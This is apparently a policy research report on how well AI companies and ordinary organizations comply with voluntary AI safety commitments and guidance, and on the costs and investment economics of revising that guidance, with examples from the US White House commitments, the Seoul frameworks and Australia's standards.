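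Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%, and the two differ only because Palantir's score is zero in the text and 100% in the results table. Either figure is the lowest for any commitment. Ten other companies also scored zero, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two of the three points.

A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish what they were doing, and they have a good reason not to describe their defenses against theft in detail. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) mentions reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack abilities without releasing the results. DeepSeek had not signed the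 White House commitments, but it would have received no credit for such tests under this rubric.

Still, the need for secrecy doesn't justify every zero. For each of the three questions about model weights, at least one company disclosed something, so the others could probably have done so without helping thieves. Eight companies also scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, though a reward scheme does little good if outsiders don't know about it.

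Other features of the rubric pushed scores up. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92.2%, but half of the companies got full credit because they made no audio or image models. The other eight averaged 83.9%. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

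The companies' own accounts are even more generous. Salesforce counted its bug bounty, which pays people who find security flaws, toward the commitment on outside reporting, but did not specify that the scheme covers its AI systems. Meta counted its public documents as information sharing, which the researchers took to mean sharing something beyond what is already public. Wang and colleagues preferred Anthropic's approach, a web page that lists each of its commitments and what it has done about them. The page also matches up overlapping commitments from the White House, G7 and Seoul texts. It is Anthropic's own view of its record, but it gives outsiders specific claims to check.

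One of the 30 questions, whether a company empowers its trust and safety team, has become more important since then. Only Google and Inflection earned the point, by building the team's reviews into product launches and authorizing it to block malicious users. The Joint Commitment of September 2026 calls for each signatory to have an internal team with the authority to make sure its safety controls work. This promise is more specific than the old one and has a deadline, so it should be easier to tell whether companies keep it.

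The White House also changed the commitments between the first two rounds of signing. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, while the September text covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. A company some way behind the leaders could have signed the July text and released its next model without the commitments applying to it. The researchers scored all 16 companies on their flagship models with the same 30 questions, so the results can't show whether the version a company signed made any difference.

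### The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their most advanced models, and four more joined later. Such a framework sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous, how the company will test for them, and what it will do if a model has them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all in extreme cases. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) set the publishing deadline as the next summit, which was held in France in February 2025.

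By December 2025, twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework for severe risks, according to Zhang and colleagues. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists the twelve as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR does not count either as such a framework.

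Sixty percent of the signatories published a framework, which isn't a great record for a commitment that takes little effort, is easy to check and is entirely within their control. The summit's effect was at most that large, because some signatories would have published a framework anyway. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. Any frameworks that large developers publish from 2026 on will be even weaker evidence of whether companies keep voluntary promises, because California now requires them by law.

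Knowing that a company has published a framework reveals little about its contents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them, and governing the process. The researchers scored each criterion from 0% to 100% and marked a framework down for phrases like "may consider".

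The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and accept that a young field will score low on it. But they also calculate that a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The difference was largest in governance, where the best provisions together would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Companies could therefore achieve much of the possible improvement by adopting provisions their competitors have already written.

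The main gaps were fairly consistent across companies:

- No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified. They mostly test for a fixed list, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.
- No company stated the risk it would accept as a combination of how bad a harm is and how likely it is. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no probability that it would tolerate.
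- Measures against loss of control, where an AI system escapes its developer's direction, were the weakest part of the plans for reducing risk. Nine of the twelve scored 10% or less on them.
- Eight companies scored 25% or less on committing to halt development when their safeguards fall short. The four best scored only 50%, and xAI's version is that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".
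- Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

A framework with vague thresholds is so hard to break that keeping it means little. The company decides what counts as "severe", and outsiders can't show that it decided wrongly. Responsible Care's promise of "ongoing reduction" in pollution had the same problem.

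These scores also rate only the written frameworks, so a company can score well with a detailed framework that nobody follows, or badly with a thin one despite having careful staff. Stelling and colleagues note, for example, that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual report on a model's testing, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. The researchers checked only whether a framework contains a given process, so a danger threshold set far too high would still earn points. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%, though the researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score.

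Eight companies appear in both studies.

| Company | White House commitments, public evidence to end of 2024 | Safety framework, 65 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The two columns are scored by very different standards, so a fall from 83% to 33% doesn't mean that OpenAI got worse. In the White House study, Wang and colleagues gave a point for any adequate evidence on a loosely worded promise, while Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI compared each framework with what a nuclear operator might have. The order of the companies is similar in both, though. Large companies that publish a lot have an advantage in the White House study, but the SaferAI team read only the frameworks, partly to remove that advantage. Some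 of the difference between companies is therefore probably real, although it could reflect how many policy staff they employ.

Amazon's case shows how much a low score can depend on what a company has not disclosed. In the White House study, Amazon got only one of the three points for protecting model weights. The safety framework it published a few weeks after the study's cutoff has nearly three pages on security, including the encryption standards, and earned the highest score of any company for protection against theft. Amazon is unlikely to have built all of those protections in a few weeks. It probably already had most of them but had not described them in connection with AI.

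### Ordinary businesses

Most organizations that use AI guidance haven't signed a voluntary commitment. They buy or adapt AI systems, and they might follow the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a national text like Australia's. Researchers know about their conduct almost entirely from surveys in which a manager answers for the whole organization.

Some of these surveys ask only whether a standard has influenced an organization. Others measure adoption or ask about particular practices, but none verifies substantive compliance.

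| What the figure measures | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on the organization's AI practices | Stanford HAI | ISO/IEC 42001, 36%; NIST framework, 33% |
| Claimed use | Fifth Quadrant | ISO standard, 36%; Australia's voluntary standard, 33%; NIST framework, 17% |
| Claimed practices | Fifth Quadrant | Documentation, 49%; named people responsible for AI, 25%; checks on vendors' claims, 21% |
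| Practices that an outsider has verified | None | No figure |

The figures for influence come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of AI data from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). Respondents named the rules and standards that shape their responsible AI work, and 60% named the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. These figures are closer to measuring awareness than use, because a company can truthfully name NIST as an influence even if its lawyers have only read the framework. According to the same report, the share of businesses with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in a year. *A view from DC*, a commentary from IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance staff, repeats the policy figures and traces some of the report's data on governance jobs to a McKinsey survey, so it doesn't add independent evidence.

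Australia has the most detailed data on how many organizations say they use voluntary AI guidance. The research firm Fifth Quadrant surveyed 418 AI decision-makers at organizations with at least 20 employees for its *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025). The survey ran in April and May 2025, seven months after the government published its Voluntary AI Safety Standard and five months before it replaced the standard. A third of the organizations said they had the standard in place, and 94% had some AI standard or guideline, which could be one they had written themselves.

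The 94% is much too high for Australian businesses as a whole. The respondents came from an online panel of business people, and all of them were already using AI or introducing it. In *Bridging the AI gap*, the SA Business Chamber in South Australia found that only 16.7% of those surveyed had an internal AI policy. The two surveys asked different questions of different people, and the chamber's figure isn't limited to firms that use AI. Estimates of uptake depend heavily on which organizations are counted.

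Fifth Quadrant also asked about 45 specific practices, such as testing systems regularly or training the people who build them, and the answers suggest that claiming to use a standard is weak evidence of following such practices. The index sorts organizations into four groups by score. In the lowest group, 81% said they had implemented standards or guidelines, but they had put in place only four or five of the 45 practices on average. In the highest group, every organization had a standard, and the average was 32 or 33 practices. The lowest group's answers look a lot like symbolic compliance, though some of those organizations may have adopted a standard recently and still be working through it.

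Managers also rated their organizations well above what their other answers supported. On human oversight, 58% gave their organization at least eight out of ten, but only 23% had specific controls for AI systems that learn or act by themselves. Fifth Quadrant reports this gap of 35 percentage points as the largest among the nine guardrails it compared. The gap depends on the practice chosen, and would be 21 points if measured against the 37% that had some way for a person to intervene in important AI decisions.

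The overall score in the index is even more lenient. An organization gets two points for each practice it has implemented and one for each it plans to implement. An organization that had implemented none of the 45 practices but planned to implement all of them would score 50 out of 100, above the national average of 43 and enough for the second-highest group, "Implementing".

A newer set of answers also went unchecked. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports an average score of 44 among nearly 250 organizations that filled in an online version of the questionnaire. The firm takes the closeness of this average to the 2025 survey's as a sign that the score is fair for the country as a whole, but similar averages can come from very different samples. Among the organizations that filled in the online version, 31% were in the lowest group and 21% in the highest, compared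 with 17% and 12% in the 2025 survey.

Of the organizations that used the online version, 45% had a committee for AI risk or governance, but only 20% had robust ways to detect when a system in use starts to go wrong, and 21% had a way for the public to seek redress. Setting up a committee is quick and visible, while monitoring a live system takes money and skilled people every month. *AI adoption insights* (2026), from the government's National AI Centre, reports a related pattern among small and medium-sized businesses, which had protected their own operations but had done less to account to customers for their use of AI.

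An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would be better evidence, since an outside auditor has to examine the organization before it gets one. However, the survey figures for the standard are not counts of certificates. A manager who has read the standard and borrowed a few ideas could reasonably answer that it is "in place".

### Whether anyone follows the same organizations over time

No public dataset appears to track the same organizations across versions of AI guidance, though several come close, each with a different gap.

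METR's *Published company policies* archives successive company frameworks, including nine versions of Anthropic's since September 2023. It is a good record of how the texts changed, which is useful for studying what revisions signal, but it does not cover what the companies did. Stelling and colleagues intend to keep their method fixed so that others can compare scores over time, but their 2024 edition also counted documents other than frameworks, so comparable scores start with the current edition. The Anthropic text they scored is already out of date because Anthropic issued version 3.0 in February 2026 and has updated it four times since.

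Australia's index has run since 2021, but each edition gives totals for that year's sample, not changes within particular organizations. Fifth Quadrant also revised the questions in 2025 to match the new voluntary standard. This kept the index relevant but made it less useful for measuring the effect of revision, because a change in the score could come from the organizations or from the questions. The government's monthly survey of small businesses covers more than 400 firms at a time, according to Australian Manufacturing's *Australian gov't report reveals growing AI adoption among SMEs*, but the National AI Centre describes the tracker's data as coming from different businesses.

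A dataset that could show what revision does to compliance would need at least the following:

- the same identifiable organizations, observed at least once before a revision and several times after it, so that researchers can estimate adjustment time
- the version each organization follows and the date it switched, including organizations that stayed on the old version or gave up on the guidance altogether
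- questions about practice that stay the same when the guidance changes, such as whether anyone tested a given system before using it
- evidence for the answers, such as test records or audit reports, at least for a random subset
- the hours and money spent on the change, divided into reusable and version-specific investment
- a comparison group whose guidance did not change over the same period, because organizations that choose to follow guidance differ from those that don't

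Australia's replacement of its voluntary standard in October 2025 was a good opportunity to study how revision affects compliance. About 138 organizations in the spring survey had said they had the standard in place. Fifth Quadrant could have asked them a year later which text they now used and what the change had cost. The results would have been rough, but more than anyone has now. If half of the 138 had answered, any percentage based on them would have had a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so only a large effect would have been visible.

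Two other research opportunities remain open. The White House study includes five of the six companies that signed the Joint Commitment in September 2026, all but xAI. Wang and colleagues released all their scores with the evidence for each, so anyone who repeats the study would have a baseline from the end of 2024 for those five. NIST has yet to publish its revised framework, and researchers who want to know how the revision affects organizations that follow version 1.0 would have to start recording their practices before it appears.

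## The work each revision creates

Australia replaced its ten guardrails with six practices, and a clause-by-clause comparison shows that much of the resulting work was renumbering. Most of the new requirements concern companies that build AI systems, but those on shutting systems down apply to everyone. The official crosswalk was meant to speed up this comparison, but about one row in six contains a faulty reference.

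To follow the steps in one organization, suppose the retailer that adopted the Voluntary AI Safety Standard in late 2024 has 300 employees, a customer chatbot from an outside supplier, and software that ranks job applicants. It has a compliance manager but no AI team.

### Finding out

The compliance manager first has to learn that the text has changed. The government doesn't know who follows its voluntary guidance, so it can't write to them. The news is more likely to come from a law firm's alert, and a company that gets no such alerts could easily miss the change. White & Case's *Australia launches new AI guidance*, one such alert, called replacing the guidance after only 12 months "somewhat surprising".

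The retailer also had good reason to think that its version was current. On 27 August 2025, Fifth Quadrant's *Turning Responsible AI into Practice* (2025) announced an online self-assessment tool that gave organizations tailored advice in line with the voluntary standard. The National AI Centre, which sponsored the tool, replaced the standard 55 days after the announcement. It had been working on the replacement since late 2024, and had said when it launched the standard that it would extend the guidance to developers. A retailer that used the tool in September still got advice on a standard that would be replaced a few weeks later. Fifth Quadrant now describes the index behind the tool as aligned with the new guidance.

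Later changes were harder to notice. In May 2026 the government opened AI.gov.au, which Lab Online's *AI.gov.au launches to help safe and responsible AI use* (2026) describes as a "front door for AI". In July the National AI Centre posted a copy of the guidance there with the clauses in one section renumbered, but the copy is still dated October 2025 and has no changelog. The requirements are the same, but a company policy that cites clause 4.2.1 now refers to a clause number that isn't in the guidance.

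The guidance may change again. In July 2026 the government announced an Office of AI and a set of "Australian Standards for AI" (Gupta, 2026, *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules*). By early December the six practices had lasted almost exactly as long as the ten guardrails did.

### Comparing the two texts

Once the compliance manager knows about the new version, someone has to compare it with the old one. In *Governance doesn't stand still*, Bloch, Guyot and Griffith, lawyers at the firm Allens, advised companies that already had an AI governance framework to do a gap analysis, checking existing practice against each new requirement. The old standard has 116 numbered clauses and the detailed version of the new guidance has 74, but many of the new clauses combine several old ones.

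The National AI Centre tells users of the old standard that the new text includes all of the old standard's practices, and refers them to the crosswalk in an appendix. The table below uses that crosswalk to trace eight clauses from two guardrails. Guardrail 9 covers record keeping, and guardrail 8 covers information sharing between the companies that build AI systems and those that use them.

| Old clause | What it asked for | Crosswalk points to | Closest match | Work for the retailer |
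|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1.1 | An inventory of AI systems | 4.1.1 | 4.1.1 | Renumber, add one field |
| 9.2.2 | A record of each system's intended uses and limits | 4.1.1 | 2.1.4 | Add foreseeable misuse |
| 9.2.4 | Technical details from the supplier | 4.5.1 (no such clause) | 4.3.1 | Renumber |
| 8.1.1 | Developers to inform the companies that use their systems | 4.5.2 (no such clause) | 4.3.2 | None, unless it counts as a developer |
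| 8.1.2 | Users to report faults and bias to suppliers | 4.5.4 (no such clause) | 4.3.3 | Renumber |
| 8.1.3 | Agreement with suppliers on who monitors and fixes what | 1.3.1 (staff training) | 1.2.1 | Renumber |
| 8.1.4 | Required information in supplier contracts | 4.3.4 | 4.3.4 | Renumber |
| 8.1.5 | Regular scheduled reviews | 4.1.1 k | 4.1.1 k | Renumber |

Both versions of the inventory list eleven things to record about each system, and ten are essentially the same. The new list drops "technical specifications" and adds the system's origin, fine-tuning and updates. The retailer has to add one column to a spreadsheet and email the chatbot's supplier.

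Guardrail 8 also changed little for a company that only buys AI. The new clause on supplier contracts differs from the old one by a comma. A developer has much more to do, because under clause 4.3.2 it should now also provide the findings of external audits. A developer of general-purpose models should also document its training data sources, share the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, and restrict access to the model weights.

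The faulty references in the table are fairly typical of the crosswalk, where 20 of the 116 rows cite at least one clause, lettered item or introduction that the new text doesn't contain. Many are off by one or two sections, which suggests that someone prepared the crosswalk from an earlier draft and didn't fully update it. The renumbering in July 2026 broke more references, and more than a quarter of the rows are now faulty.

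References to a real clause on the wrong subject are probably more harmful, because readers have less reason to doubt them. For example, the crosswalk matches the old requirement to analyze staff training needs with a clause on supply chain responsibilities. The training requirement still exists one section later, but a compliance manager who relied on the crosswalk could conclude that it had been removed.

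The new guidance seems to have dropped some old requirements. The crosswalk matches two of them, on controlling document versions and keeping auditable monitoring logs, to an introduction on record keeping. The new text has neither that introduction nor an equivalent clause for either requirement. The retailer should probably keep its logs anyway, but a company that starts with the new text may never think to create them.

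Even an error-free crosswalk would have left work to do, because this one shows where each old requirement went but not which requirements are new. To find those, the compliance manager has to look for clauses that no old clause maps to. The October 2025 text had 31 of them, but some are old requirements that the faulty references miss, such as 4.3.2, so someone has to read all 31 to identify the new ones.

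### Deciding what applies

Eleven of the 74 new clauses apply only to developers. A retailer that buys its AI from others might still be covered, because the new definition of a developer is wider than the old one. The old standard, in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The 10 guardrails*, defined developers as organizations that design, develop, test and provide AI technologies. The new definition includes anyone who adapts an AI system or combines a model with other components, such as a database, and one organization can have several roles.

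If the retailer's own IT staff connected the chatbot to the product catalogue, the retailer is arguably a developer. It would then need ways for customers to contest the chatbot's decisions and for staff to intervene while it is running. The compliance manager may not know how the chatbot works, and the IT staff are unlikely to have read the definitions, so this step can easily stall until a lawyer or senior manager settles the question. Because the guidance is voluntary, the retailer can also decide that it isn't a developer without anyone checking.

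### Changing controls, training and contracts

The biggest new task for an ordinary user of AI is planning how to shut a system down. The old standard had no clause on this, and the new guidance has four. Under them, the organization should decide in advance when it would shut a system down, who would make the decision, how it would tell customers, what would happen to the data, and how critical work would continue. For its hiring software, the retailer would decide whether to keep or delete the applicants' records. The IT manager would do most of this work, and finding out what else depends on the software is likely to take longer than writing the plan.

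The rest of the update is mainly paperwork, such as rewriting a manual that has a chapter for each guardrail. White & Case says that organizations can keep relying on policies based on the old standard and may revise them in time. That advice is sensible, but it gives no date, and the National AI Centre set no transition period, so organizations are likely to put the update behind work that has a deadline.

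Training has to wait until the new procedures exist. Employees who already check the chatbot's answers need to learn who can order a shutdown and what to tell customers when one happens. The change from guardrail 5 to practice 6 does not itself require retraining them. The session is short, but department heads have to release employees from other work to attend.

The retailer needs a supplier's agreement to update their contract. The old standard included advice on suppliers under nine of its ten guardrails, mostly to put the agreed responsibilities in contracts. A contract that describes those responsibilities without citing a guardrail needs no change, but one that cites "guardrail 8" does. A large software company has little reason to reopen a contract for a retailer with 300 employees, so the change will probably wait for renewal. A three-year contract signed in early 2025 would then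 cite the guardrails for more than two years after they were replaced.

### Gathering evidence and being reassessed

A company can collect records of a new control only once the control is in use. The retailer can write a shutdown plan in a week, but it has no evidence that the plan works until it runs a test. In Australia, nobody will ask for that evidence unless a customer does, because the guidance has no certificate. The retailer could therefore stop after rewriting its manual, or never rewrite it, without consequences.

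Revisions of certified standards, by contrast, can give companies a deadline for moving to the new edition. A well-documented recent example is ISO/IEC 27001:2022, on information security. The International Accreditation Forum, an association of the bodies that approve certifiers, gave certified companies three years to move from the 2013 edition (IAF, 2023). Certificates for the older edition were not valid after 31 October 2025 (British Assessment Bureau, *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Transition Policy*, 2023).

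The Cloud Security Alliance's *How to Prepare for ISO/IEC 27001:2022* lists what an auditor had to review during the transition, including a gap analysis, an updated statement of which security controls the company uses, any changes to its risk treatment plan, and whether the new controls work. These are much the same steps as the retailer's, except that an outsider checks them by a fixed date.

The certifiers had to be reassessed too. INAB's *Transition Requirements for ISO/IEC 27001:2022* (2023), from Ireland's national accreditation board, gave them until 31 October 2023, two years before their clients' deadline. The transition rules also changed. According to Brand Compliance's *Changes to transition requirements ISO 27001:2022*, in February 2023 the forum gave certifiers six more months to do initial audits and recertifications against the old edition. It also raised the minimum extra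 audit time from half a day to a full day, unless the company was due for recertification. A page from NSAI, Ireland's standards body, cites the new rules but gives the old half-day figure, so even professionals can be slow to catch a revision.

The new edition also led to a revision of the standard that auditors follow. IAF lists an update to match the new security controls as one of the main changes, and IAF (2024) gave certifiers two years to adopt the revised standard.

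The only published cost figure is for the extra day of audit, which covers the auditor's time but not the company's own work on the gap analysis, documents and new controls. There seems to be no published measurement of the total cost, or of the cost of moving to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, which has no certificates and so leaves no audit records. Payment-card security has better records, but they show compliance rather than cost.

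Organizations can also be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, so its first revision will probably bring a similar transition. The comparison is weaker for the NIST framework or Australia's guidance, where organizations have no deadline or auditor to make them finish the transition.

### How long practice stays current

A simple calculation shows how much the revision interval matters. Suppose a new version appears every *T* months, and an organization starts adapting on the day of publication and takes *L* months. It is behind for *L* months of each cycle and up to date for the other *T* − *L*. Its practice therefore matches the current version for this share of the time:

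1 − *L*/*T*

If *L* is at least as long as *T*, the share is zero, because a new version arrives before the organization has caught up with the last one.

The table's figures are illustrative and assume 400 hours of work per revision. Nobody has measured the adjustment time or the hours of work for any AI guidance.

| Months between versions | Time on the current version, if adjustment takes 12 months | Time on the current version, if adjustment takes 6 months | Hours of work per year |
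|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0% | 50% | 400 |
| 24 | 50% | 75% | 200 |
| 36 | 67% | 83% | 133 |

At Australia's 13-month interval between revisions, an organization that needed a year to adapt would be up to date only 8% of the time and would spend about 370 hours a year adapting.

Halving the adjustment time does as much to keep practice current as doubling the interval between versions, but it reduces yearly hours only if the organization adapts faster because there is less to do. A better crosswalk would help with both because it removes work. Hiring a consultant to finish sooner would only help keep practice current.

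By the same formula, ISO/IEC 27001 seems to be revised slowly enough for companies to keep up. The 2013 edition lasted about nine years. If the 2022 edition lasts as long, even a company that used the full three-year transition period would be up to date for two thirds of that time.

The calculation is crude in ways that probably make frequent revision look worse than it is:

- It treats an organization as behind until it has finished everything. The retailer's inventory met nearly all of the new requirement on the first day.
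- It assumes that every revision takes the same number of hours. A text that changes every three years probably changes more each time, so the yearly work may not fall all the way to 133 hours.
- It measures agreement with the latest text, not safety. An organization can be behind on clause numbers and still test its systems carefully.

It is too optimistic in one respect, because organizations rarely start on the day of publication. Any delay in noticing adds to *L*.

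### Why small firms bear more per head

Most of the steps take about as long in a small firm as in a large one. Both have to read the same 74 clauses, check the same crosswalk and decide whether the firm is a developer. Training is the main exception, because the time it takes grows with the number of employees.

As another illustration, suppose a revision takes 300 hours whatever the firm's size, plus half an hour of training for each employee. A firm with 50 employees spends 325 hours, or 6.5 hours per employee. A firm with 5,000 spends 2,800 hours, or about 34 minutes per employee. The smaller firm spends nearly twelve times as much time per employee.

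Small firms probably also take longer to adapt. If the small firm has one person who can spend 20 hours a month on the revision, the work takes 16 months. That is longer than Australia's 13-month interval, so the firm never catches up. A large firm whose team can spend 500 hours a month would finish in less than six months. In ISO/IEC 27001 transitions, the extra audit time could vary with a company's size and complexity, but even the smallest company needed at least one extra day.

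The difference is smaller in practice than in this example. Small firms usually have fewer AI systems to document and test, and a firm that relies on one well-known product may be able to leave much of the work to its supplier. The National AI Centre also published a shorter version of the new guidance, *Foundations*, partly for small businesses, though White & Case notes that the two versions are divided by an organization's experience with AI, not its size. The official crosswalk covers only the detailed version, so it doesn't help a small firm that followed the old standard and wants to move to *Foundations*.

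There is little direct evidence on how the work created by revisions varies with firm size. The government's page *Discover your responsible AI maturity* acknowledges that smaller organizations may lack large teams or budgets. In explaining its update, the National AI Centre cites Fifth Quadrant's finding that confidence in responsible AI had fallen among organizations with 20 to 99 employees. The survey predates the new guidance, so the revision can't explain the fall. The centre also reports that most industry representatives it consulted wanted simpler guidance, especially for small and medium-sized firms. The revision probably made compliance easier for small firms that had never used the old standard, but it created extra work for firms that had already adopted it.

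## Expected revisions and the decision to invest

An organization that expects guidance to change soon has a reason to put off following it, because a revision could waste part of what it spends. Researchers have tested this idea mostly on power plants, factories and other large investments, and they usually find that uncertainty about policy delays them. There is much less research on compliance spending. The closest case involves two new American accounting standards. The firms most affected by the change spent more on their computer systems before the rules took effect. A likely reason is that much of this spending would have been useful whatever the rules became.

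### Why waiting can be worth money

A company can sell a delivery van it no longer needs, but it can't sell a policy manual built around ten numbered guardrails once the government replaces them. Ben Bernanke argued in 1983 that when a firm can't get its money back and the future is uncertain, waiting has a value of its own. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the full theory in a 1994 book.

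In this theory, a firm that waits can still invest if the news is good, losing only the profits from the delay, while a firm that invests before getting bad news cannot recover the cost. So it makes sense to invest only if the expected gain exceeds the cost by a margin that grows with uncertainty. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open an option value.

*When Do Firms Invest Green?* (Dolls, Link and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a firm considering replacing a fossil-fuel boiler with a heat pump, which pays off only if the carbon price is high enough. Suppose the firm breaks even at €80 a ton and expects €100, but the price could settle up to 50% above or below that, between €50 and €150. The heat pump pays off on average, but if the price settles at €50, the firm loses money for as long as it owns the equipment. With the same 50% uncertainty, the firm would be safe from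 any loss only if it expected at least €160, because the lowest possible price would then be €80.

### A rule for one year

The same reasoning gives a simple rule for guidance. Suppose an organization spends *C* to set up a program that follows the guidance, and the program brings a benefit *B* in its first year, perhaps because customers ask for it or it prevents a costly failure. The issuer revises the guidance at the end of that year with probability *p*. A share *s* of the spending is reusable, so adapting to the new version costs (1 − *s*)*C*. The organization can start now, or wait a year and follow the version current then.

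If it starts now, its expected net cost is *C* + *p*(1 − *s*)*C* − *B*. If it waits, its cost is *C*. Benefits after the first year are the same either way, so they cancel out. Starting now is therefore better when

*B* > *p*(1 − *s*)*C*

This ignores discounting, the small advantage of paying a bill later.

Suppose a program costs 100 and brings 40 in its first year, with an even chance of a revision. If nothing is reusable, starting now has an expected loss of 50 against a gain of 40, so the organization waits. If 60% is reusable, the expected loss is 20 and the organization starts now. The decision changes at a reusable share of 20%, which isn't demanding. The table gives the expected loss for other values, with the same cost and benefit.

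| Chance of revision within a year | Nothing reusable | 30% reusable | 60% reusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20, start now | 14, start now | 8, start now |
| 50% | 50, wait | 35, start now | 20, start now |
| 80% | 80, wait | 56, wait | 32, start now |

With 60% reusable, the organization starts now unless the revision is certain, and even then it would only be indifferent.

An organization can do better by applying the rule to each part of the program. Suppose the reusable part costs 60 and brings 30 of the first-year benefit, while the version-specific part costs 40 and brings 10. With an even chance of revision, the reusable part has no expected loss, so it should start at once. The version-specific part has an expected loss of 20 and a benefit of only 10, so it should wait. Compared with waiting on everything, starting everything now brings an expected net benefit of 20, and splitting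 the program brings 30. The Australian retailer could have listed its AI systems and tested its chatbot right away. It could have postponed the manual, which had a chapter for each guardrail, or arranged it by subject so that more of it survived.

If the chance of a revision is the same every year, an organization that waits this year faces the same choice next year and waits again, so it never adopts the guidance. In the example where nothing is reusable, keeping up with revisions would cost an expected 50 a year for a benefit of 40.

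Frequent revision may also favor symbolic compliance. A statement on a website that the company supports the guidance might cost 2 and bring 15 in goodwill. The company loses almost nothing if the next version makes the statement obsolete, so it passes the test at any revision rate. *U.S. corporations' climate change strategies in response to foreign and domestic regulation* starts from a similar expectation, that uncertainty encourages gestures and discourages commitments that outsiders could hold a firm to. It found that firms with experience of both domestic and foreign regulation were less likely to have plans for cutting emissions than firms with experience of only one. This is indirect support at best, because dealing with two regulators differs from dealing with one that keeps changing the rules.

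The rule needs another term if the issuer might withdraw a requirement altogether. If withdrawal would make the program worthless, an organization that waited would save the whole cost. With a probability *q* of withdrawal, starting now is better when *B* > *p*(1 − *s*)*C* + *qC*. In the example with 60% reuse, waiting is better if the chance of withdrawal is above 20%. The extra term matters mostly for work that has no other purpose, unlike an inventory of AI systems, which would be useful even without guidance.

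Past revisions give a rough estimate of *p*. Four governments replaced their first AI texts after eleven to thirteen months, so 50% within a year is a reasonable guess for a new government text. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years. If a revision of ISO/IEC 42001 were equally likely in each of those years, the chance in any one year would be about 20%, and the organization in the example would start even if none of its work were reusable. Adopters of the NIST framework could apply the rule to each category separately, because they know the material on diversity is due to be removed but have no particular reason to expect the advice on testing to be removed.

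Managers rarely make these calculations, and few could quantify the first-year benefit. The rule is more useful for showing whether each factor encourages or discourages investment.

### Evidence that uncertainty delays investment

Many American states require electricity suppliers to get a set share of their power from renewable sources. A wind farm built to meet such a law is expensive to move and worth much less if the law is repealed, so investors should care whether the state can be trusted to keep it. Kira Fabrizio measured that trust by looking at laws to restructure electricity markets, which 24 states passed between 1996 and 2001 and eight later repealed.

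*Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Fabrizio, 2011) compares the renewable capacity that firms added each year before and after a state adopted its renewables law, using data from 1990 to 2010. Yearly additions rose by 176 megawatts (from 28 to 204) in states with no past repeal, but by only 63 megawatts (from 45 to 108) in states that had repealed restructuring. The gap remained after controlling for electricity prices, existing capacity, politics and fixed differences between states. The published version, *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment* (Fabrizio, 2013), also concludes that firms responded less to a new law in states with a record of reversal.

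Fabrizio also separated the demand created by a state's own law from demand in the surrounding region. A past repeal nearly wiped out investment's response to the state's own unmet demand but had no clear effect on its response to regional demand. The rule predicts this because a plant that can sell across the border depends less on one state's law, much as an AI inventory doesn't depend on one version of a standard. The study includes only eight repealing states. Fabrizio found no differences between those states and the others in their renewables laws or in other factors that would affect investment.

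Ishii and Yan (2004) studied an earlier stage of the same restructuring, when states were still deciding whether to adopt it. In *Investment under Regulatory Uncertainty* they found that from 1996 to 2000 firms invested less in new power plants in states where the passage of a restructuring law was more uncertain. They then modeled the decisions of major independent power producers and found that leaving out the value of waiting can lead to different conclusions about how restructuring itself affected investment. A regulator who ignores the months of uncertainty before a rule might therefore attribute to the rule changes in investment that the uncertainty caused.

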